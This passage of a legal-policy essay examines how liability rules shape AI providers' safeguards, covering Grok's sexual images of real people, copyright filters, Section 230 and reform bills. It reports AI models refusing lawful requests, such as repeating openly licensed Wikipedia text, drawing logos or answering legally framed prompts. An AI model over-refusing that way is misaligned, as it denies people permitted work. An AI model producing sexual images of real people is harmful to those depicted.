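Around the start of 2026, users of X were asking xAI's Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but did not stop Grok from making the images. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Two days later X announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

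Regulators and bad publicity explain this change better than American liability law, because most of the lawsuits over Grok came later. Ofcom's involvement, the two blocks and the public anger all came within a week, so the timing does not show which mattered most.

### Refusing too much

Safeguards can also block lawful requests. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT models occasionally declined to repeat a Wikipedia text because of its length and "copyright policies", although Wikipedia's open licence lets anyone reuse its text. The refusals are consistent with a model reacting to the form of a request, such as one to repeat a long text, without checking whether the text may be copied.

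Researchers have built tests for over-refusal, but these mainly use safe requests that sound dangerous. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the two best known. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Neither has a category for copyright, so a model's score on them does not show how often it refuses to write a lawful parody.

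*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* used OR-Bench to study small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. Telling the models that a request came from a legal setting made them refuse more often. The study covered criminal law, so it does not show whether the same happens with copyright. If it does, a designer who explains that the studio has given permission may be no less likely to be refused.

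The image study by Hoag and colleagues does not measure over-refusal either. It found that DALL·E 3 refused 24% of requests to draw company logos, but it did not count how many of those requests were lawful. Many would have been, since a student or a journalist can often show a logo legally.

### What made providers act

In March 2026, Amazon's image models refused about 43% of prompts on average and Stability AI's refused fewer than 2%, although the same American copyright law applied to both companies. Stability was the one that artists and Getty had sued over images, so being sued does not reliably make a provider refuse more. Differences between their customers do not fully explain the gap either, because the researchers accessed both companies' models through the same Amazon service for businesses. The remaining explanation is that the companies made different choices about how much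 risk to take and how useful to make their products.

Outside pressure seems to work best when somebody asks for a specific measure and can quickly impose consequences. The music publishers asked for a guardrail that already existed, and the judge favoured the idea. Two governments blocked Grok. OpenAI wanted licences from the studios that were complaining. Midjourney received letters from Disney and Universal, but it had less to lose by ignoring them if its customers were paying partly for the studios' characters.

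Because no researcher has tested the same service before and after a lawsuit, these explanations are inferred from timing. Hoag and colleagues ran their tests of image models in March 2026, the month the Supreme Court decided *Cox*. Repeating those tests now would show whether providers have relaxed their safeguards since contributory claims became harder to win.

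## What each rule rewards when a provider decides how much to refuse

A provider can nearly always make its model refuse more. It can train the model to decline more requests, set its output filter to block images on weaker evidence, or close accounts sooner. Each step costs money and turns away some lawful requests. How much it lowers the provider's legal risk depends on the kind of claim, and for some claims it makes almost no difference.

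### Refusal and copyright claims

After *Cox*, modest efforts to discourage infringement help a provider defend against a contributory claim, but further efforts add very little. The Supreme Court gave Cox credit for its warnings and suspensions, and a model provider can easily produce similar evidence by forbidding infringement in its terms of use and training its model to decline requests that name famous characters. A more accurate filter would hardly strengthen the defence, because a general model has substantial lawful uses whether it blocks half of all infringing requests or nearly all of them. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) advises AI companies that design choices, internal and external messages, and how they present a service will be critical. On that advice, reviewing advertisements may protect a company more than improving its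 filter.

Under the inducement rule, refusing requests helps a provider more if it has also promoted infringement. But if a provider later removes a refusal, a studio could present the removal as inducement, so a provider that is unsure how strict to be has a reason to start with a weak safeguard.

Refusal can help a provider much more against a vicarious claim. Refusals are further evidence of control, but a hosted service already has plenty of control, and the provider may gain a lot on the question of profit. If subscribers learn that the service will not draw film superheroes, the studio will struggle to show that infringing pictures attract them. Enough refusal could defeat the whole claim, but a little would not remove the attraction.

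When the parties dispute who made the copy, a studio can argue that a company that trains its model to refuse some pictures and supply others is shaping the content, and therefore makes the output. The Munich court reasoned in a similar way when it held OpenAI responsible for how its models worked. But the company had already selected the training material and built the model, so the refusals add little to its responsibility. If the model refuses ordinary requests for a protected work, most of the copies it still produces will go to users who worked to get them, and those are the copies a court is most likely to attribute to the user.

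If the court decides that the company made the copies, trying to prevent them is no defence. American copyright owners usually claim damages for each work rather than each copy, which considerably weakens what might otherwise be the strongest reason to refuse.

### Refusal and claims over false or dangerous answers

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, examined how Section 230 might affect chatbot design. A search tool that only quotes other people's web pages may keep its immunity even if the quotations are horrific. If the company fine-tunes the model to leave out the worst material and write its own summary, it may lose that immunity and face a lawsuit over the model's remaining errors. A company that doesn't intervene would then be safer than one that does. Copyright law creates the opposite incentive, because a tool that relies heavily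 on one source has a weaker fair use defence. A company that switches to quotations to avoid defamation claims may therefore invite copyright claims.

Subsection (c)(2) of Section 230, which protects good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material, might solve this problem. Henderson and colleagues point out that, unlike subsection (c)(1), it does not require the material to come from somebody else. They propose reading it broadly, so that trying to remove false speech does not make a provider liable when it otherwise would not be. But they doubt that courts would extend it to messages the company wrote itself.

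Even on their reading, the provision would not protect the company in example (b) if its chatbot accused someone of a crime despite being trained not to. The provision covers removing other people's content, not a failed attempt to correct the company's own.

Where the claimant must prove fault, refusal training has a clearer value because it is evidence of reasonable care. How much it helps the provider depends on what other developers do. Once a company matches usual industry practice, further training may prevent some accusations but will add little to its defence against a negligence claim.

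### Whether safeguards add to exposure

Prodigy's experience, which Perry and Zarsky discuss, is the main precedent for the fear that safeguards increase a company's legal risk. Henderson and colleagues see a similar danger in training on human feedback, in which people rate or correct a model's answers. This training reduces harmful answers, but a claimant could use it to show that the company knew what its model might produce.

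Prodigy lost the defence a bookshop would have had because it moderated its users' posts. A company whose chatbot writes its own answers has no such defence to lose, since it is probably the source of those answers whether or not it trains the model to refuse. The early cases also suggest that safeguards help providers in court. OpenAI defeated Mark Walters's claim partly with expert evidence about its efforts to prevent errors. Robby Starbuck's best evidence of Google's knowledge is the notices he sent, not anything Google learned by testing its models.

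Testing can increase a company's liability if the company finds a problem and releases the model anyway. Suppose its testers record that the model recites a particular novel, and the company does not fix it. The record could help the novelist prove wilful infringement, which raises the maximum statutory damages for that book fivefold. Not testing is a poor way to avoid this risk, because a court can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as it did in the Aimster case, and a claimant who has to prove only negligence can argue that a careful company would have tested.

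A company can also reduce its exposure by giving up control, for example by publishing a model's weights. Lichtman and Eric Posner (2004), writing with Grokster in mind, argued in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* that courts should be sceptical when a defendant blames its lack of control on its own choice of technology or contract. The argument is weaker for published weights, because companies also release them so that researchers can study them and customers can run them privately. It would fairly apply to a company that published a model mainly to escape responsibility for what the model generates.

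### Two hundred works and one filter

An American copyright owner who registered a work in time can choose statutory damages instead of proving a loss. The court makes one award of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, however many copies the defendant made. The $1.5 billion ceiling in *Cox* therefore depended on the number of works, not the far larger number of notices.

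The effect of this on a provider's choice of filter is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a group of studios sues an image service, on these assumptions:

- The studios own 200 registered works, and the court counts each one separately.
- Users tried 100 times to get an infringing picture from each work. Without a filter, all 20,000 attempts would have succeeded.
- The filter is equally good at protecting every work, and its failures are independent, so a miss on one attempt makes a miss on the next neither more nor less likely.
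- Every picture that gets past the filter infringes, and the court holds that the company made it.

If the filter blocks 95% of attempts, the chance that it stops all 100 attempts on a given work is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The chance of at least one infringing copy is therefore 99.4%, and the company can expect to have infringed about 199 of the 200 works. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, with the awards rounded:

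| Attempts blocked | Infringing pictures | Works infringed | Total at $750 a work | Total at $30,000 a work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 200 | $150,000 | $6 million |
| 95% | 1,000 | 199 | $149,000 | $5.97 million |
| 99% | 200 | 127 | $95,000 | $3.8 million |
| 99.9% | 20 | 19 | $14,000 | $570,000 |

The 95% filter prevents 19,000 infringing pictures but spares the company only about one award. Improving it to 99.9% prevents just 980 more pictures but spares the company another 180 awards, because each work then has only a 9.5% chance of being copied. A company that can't do better than 95% has almost no reason to build a filter if it considers only the number of awards.

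The size of the awards gives the company a better reason to filter. A judge or jury chooses the figure within the range, and a company that stopped 19 out of 20 attempts has a good argument for a low one. It can also argue that any infringement was not wilful. If the studios proved wilfulness, the maximum for 199 works would rise from about $6 million to nearly $30 million. The filter could therefore save the company up to $24 million, even though it protected only one work completely. This benefit is uncertain, since the jury in *Cox* found wilful infringement despite Cox's warnings and suspensions.

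The assumption that failures are independent matters most. Real filters tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. If a filter always recognised 190 of the characters and never recognised the other ten, it would still block 95% of attempts, but the company would infringe ten works instead of 199. A provider with such a filter gains a great deal from finding the characters it misses. If the failures instead come from many small variations in pose and wording, adding a few names to a list will not help much.

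Attempts are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A famous superhero might attract 10,000 attempts, and even the 99.9% filter would almost certainly let at least one through. Closing the accounts of people who keep trying would reduce the number of attempts. With 50 attempts on each work instead of 100, the 99.9% filter would leave about ten works infringed instead of 19.

### The same sum with users as the copiers

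If the court holds that only the users made the copies, then under *Cox* the company owes nothing on a contributory claim, assuming it has not promoted infringement. This is true whether it uses no filter, the 95% filter or the 99.9% filter.

Users' total liability, by contrast, falls in proportion to the infringements that the filter prevents. Suppose that each attempt came from a different person. Without a filter, 20,000 people would each owe at least $750 ($15 million in total) unless they could prove that they infringed innocently. The 95% filter would reduce that to 1,000 people and $750,000, and the 99.9% filter to 20 people and $15,000. The company that pays for the filter would receive none of these savings, which are also largely theoretical because studios rarely find it worthwhile to sue individuals over one picture.

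If a vicarious claim succeeded, the original table would apply again, because the company would be liable for its users' copies. It would probably still owe only one award per work. In 2011, a federal judge in New York ruled that record companies suing the file-sharing service LimeWire could not collect a separate award for each user who had copied the same song.

A provider deciding how much to spend on refusal must guess whether a court will find that the provider or its users made the copies. The more confident it is that courts will say the users did, the less a better filter is worth to it. Even a modest chance of direct liability can justify some spending, though, because awards can run to millions of dollars.

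### The cost of refusing lawful requests

The table leaves out lawful requests. A filter strict enough to block 99.9% of infringing attempts will probably also block parodies, news illustrations and drawings by the studios' own staff. Suppose users made 100,000 lawful requests involving the same works, and the 95% filter wrongly refused 1% of them while the 99.9% filter refused 10%. The stricter filter would prevent 980 more infringing pictures and refuse 9,000 more lawful ones. It would also save the company 180 awards, worth $135,000 at the minimum rate. The company would save money overall as long as each additional wrongful refusal cost it less than $15. If it expected awards of $30,000, the threshold would be $600.

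Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, explained this problem for companies that host other people's websites. In his example, a photograph is worth 200 to a website's owner. It has a one-in-ten chance of infringing, and infringement does harm worth 1,000. Two filters each cost 20 per photograph. The first catches half of the infringing photographs and never removes a lawful one. The second catches 60% but also removes a tenth of the lawful ones.

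An owner who ran the site on her own computer would choose the accurate filter, because it leaves her with a net value of 120 per photograph, compared with 110 for the aggressive one. A hosting company liable for the infringement would choose the aggressive filter. It receives a flat fee and loses nothing when a lawful photograph is removed, so it considers only its filtering and liability costs, which are 70 with the accurate filter and 60 with the aggressive one. Hamdani concluded that full liability would make hosts censor too much.

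Lichtman and Posner replied that this misdescribes the problem, because no seller in a competitive market captures the full value of what it sells. In their view, the concern is that internet users benefit others, such as merchants and friends, who do not pay for the connection. A restaurant also brings customers to neighbouring shops, but nobody suggests that a city should stop enforcing its health code to keep restaurants open. Lichtman and Posner thought the government should subsidise access and keep the liability if liability raised prices and drove useful subscribers away.

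Their reply suits computer viruses, the subject they were writing about. An internet provider that blocks a virus deprives nobody of anything valuable, and customers who fear viruses may stop using the internet. By contrast, a blocked parody is a real loss to the person who wanted it, and infringing pictures do not drive other subscribers away. Hamdani's analysis therefore fits an image service better. It also applies when a court treats the company as the maker of the copy, since that changes who is liable but the user is still the one who wanted the picture.

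One of Hamdani's remedies was to keep strict liability but reduce the penalties. He thought this would work only where the intermediary loses income each time it removes something lawful, as an auction site does when it takes a percentage of each sale. An image service that sells credits for each picture also loses income when it refuses a lawful request, while one with a flat subscription mostly does not. Selling credits gives a company a stronger reason to avoid wrongful refusals, but it also makes a vicarious claim easier.

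Strict rules on defamation could have a similar effect. A company cannot predict what its model will say about each person, so the safest model might say only flattering things about people or refuse to discuss them. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a model that conceals the truth about a sexual predator. For the chatbot in example (b), the simplest precaution would be to decline every question about a named person's criminal record, including a landlord's question about someone who did go to prison for fraud. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* makes the same point using the Supreme Court's 1964 decision protecting newspapers from defamation suits by public officials, arguing that fear of damages makes speakers avoid both false statements and "anything that could conceivably cross the line".

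Weak liability rules can also lead companies to choose the wrong precautions. Henderson and colleagues expect that a company could respond to a negligence standard by adding more warnings that users should not trust the model's answers, which is cheaper than making the answers accurate. If courts required proof that the company knew about a falsehood, the company might avoid finding out what its model generates.

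### Proposals that would change the sums

Henderson and colleagues would drop the requirement to prove a state of mind when an AI system makes a false statement, because software does not have one. They would ask instead whether the company had designed the system using standard practices for reducing the risk, and give it a safe harbour if it had. This remains an academic proposal for defamation. If a copyright version set the standard at a filter that blocks 95% of attempts, a company that built one would owe nothing, instead of paying for 199 works as in the table. The main objection is that no company would have a legal reason to do better than the standard. Whoever wrote the standard would also decide how many lawful requests models refuse.

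Later writers have disagreed about the state of mind that defamation law requires. Grimmelmann's reading list *AI and Defamation* includes an article in which Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin maintain that AI systems lack the intentions that some kinds of liability require, which supports an objective standard. The list also includes Dan Burk's argument that AI outputs are not meaningful enough to be defamatory. If Burk were right, there would be no need for a safe harbour, but a customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading Google's AI Overview, which suggests that the customer found it meaningful.

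Anderson proposed a copyright rule similar to the law on defective products. A court would ask whether the developer could reasonably have designed or run its system in a way that reduced infringement. It would consider whether the developer used filters, attacked its own model to find weaknesses, closed repeat infringers' accounts, and perhaps was willing to let outsiders study the model. Unlike *Cox*, this rule would reward each sensible improvement. Anderson admits that courts would struggle to decide what was reasonable at a particular time, because the technology changes quickly and companies keep their methods secret. He wrote before *Cox*, and lower courts can no longer adopt his test for contributory claims without legislation from Congress.

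No American statute requires notice and takedown for a model's outputs. Henderson and colleagues think it could work when a model keeps repeating the same error, even though there is usually no stored copy to remove. Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers is a private version, under which it must investigate reports that Claude is reproducing lyrics. In the example, such a rule could free the company from damages until the studios complained about a particular character, which it would then have to block properly. The company would then concentrate on the works that users request. But people abuse takedown systems, and somebody who had in fact been convicted of a crime could report the chatbot's accurate answer as false. A company that wanted to avoid trouble would probably suppress the answer.

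American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* describes the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a 2023 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have withdrawn immunity from claims involving the use or provision of generative AI. The bill expired when the congressional term ended in January 2025. Such a law would spare people like the claimant in example (b) years of argument about immunity, though they would probably win that argument anyway. The phrase "use or provision" is also broad. A website that used a language model to look for abusive posts might lose its immunity for a post the model missed, which would discourage a useful safeguard.

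The American Action Forum reports the objection that liability would hurt AI innovation and American competitiveness. It expects that the opposite law, which would exempt developers from liability for content that users direct their models to generate, would let harmful material spread. It prefers laws against specific, well-defined harms.

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. If Grok produces a sexual picture of a real person and a user posts it on X, X must take it down. The act does not require Grok to refuse to make the picture, and a private image generator with no public forum is largely outside the removal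 rule. X still has some reason to make Grok refuse, since each refusal avoids a later removal. Victims get a quick remedy without having to prove anybody's fault. Critics object that the short deadline and the lack of a penalty for false requests will lead platforms to remove lawful pictures.

The AI LEAD Act, a broader bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December 2026, and it will expire in January 2027 if it hasn't passed by then. The bill would most help families like Sewell Setzer's, who would no longer have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. It would also give developers a reason to adopt any safeguard that a jury might later consider reasonable.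 Uncertainty about what a jury would expect would be expensive for small developers, and a jury that has just heard about a death is unlikely to give much weight to the lawful conversations that a stricter model would have refused.

A developer might also argue that such laws restrict speech. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, and Peter Salib disputes this in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024). If Salib is right, Congress has much more freedom to decide what models must refuse. Users could still claim a right to receive the answers, and the judge in the Setzer case allowed Character Technologies to make that argument on their behalf.

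The reform most likely to change providers' expected copyright liability is a statute reversing part of *Cox*, which the Register of Copyrights suggested in May 2026. Congress does not appear to have passed one. If the statute made companies liable when they know of specific infringement and fail to take simple measures against it, expected liability would no longer be zero for any work the studios had reported. The argument for this change is Justice Sotomayor's point that a provider now has no legal reason to act on infringement it knows about.

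Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, defends the present rule. He argues that liability should usually fall on the users who break the law, because the threat of massive damages for their misconduct could discourage companies from developing useful technology. He expects AI developers to escape contributory liability unless they designed or marketed their systems for infringement. Cotropia and Gibson also welcome the ruling, but their test of whether a company can stop infringement without harming lawful uses suggests a compromise in which Congress would leave internet providers alone and impose a duty only on services that can see and block a particular output. Even that duty would need limits for an image service, because a company notified about a superhero might block every picture of him, including parodies.
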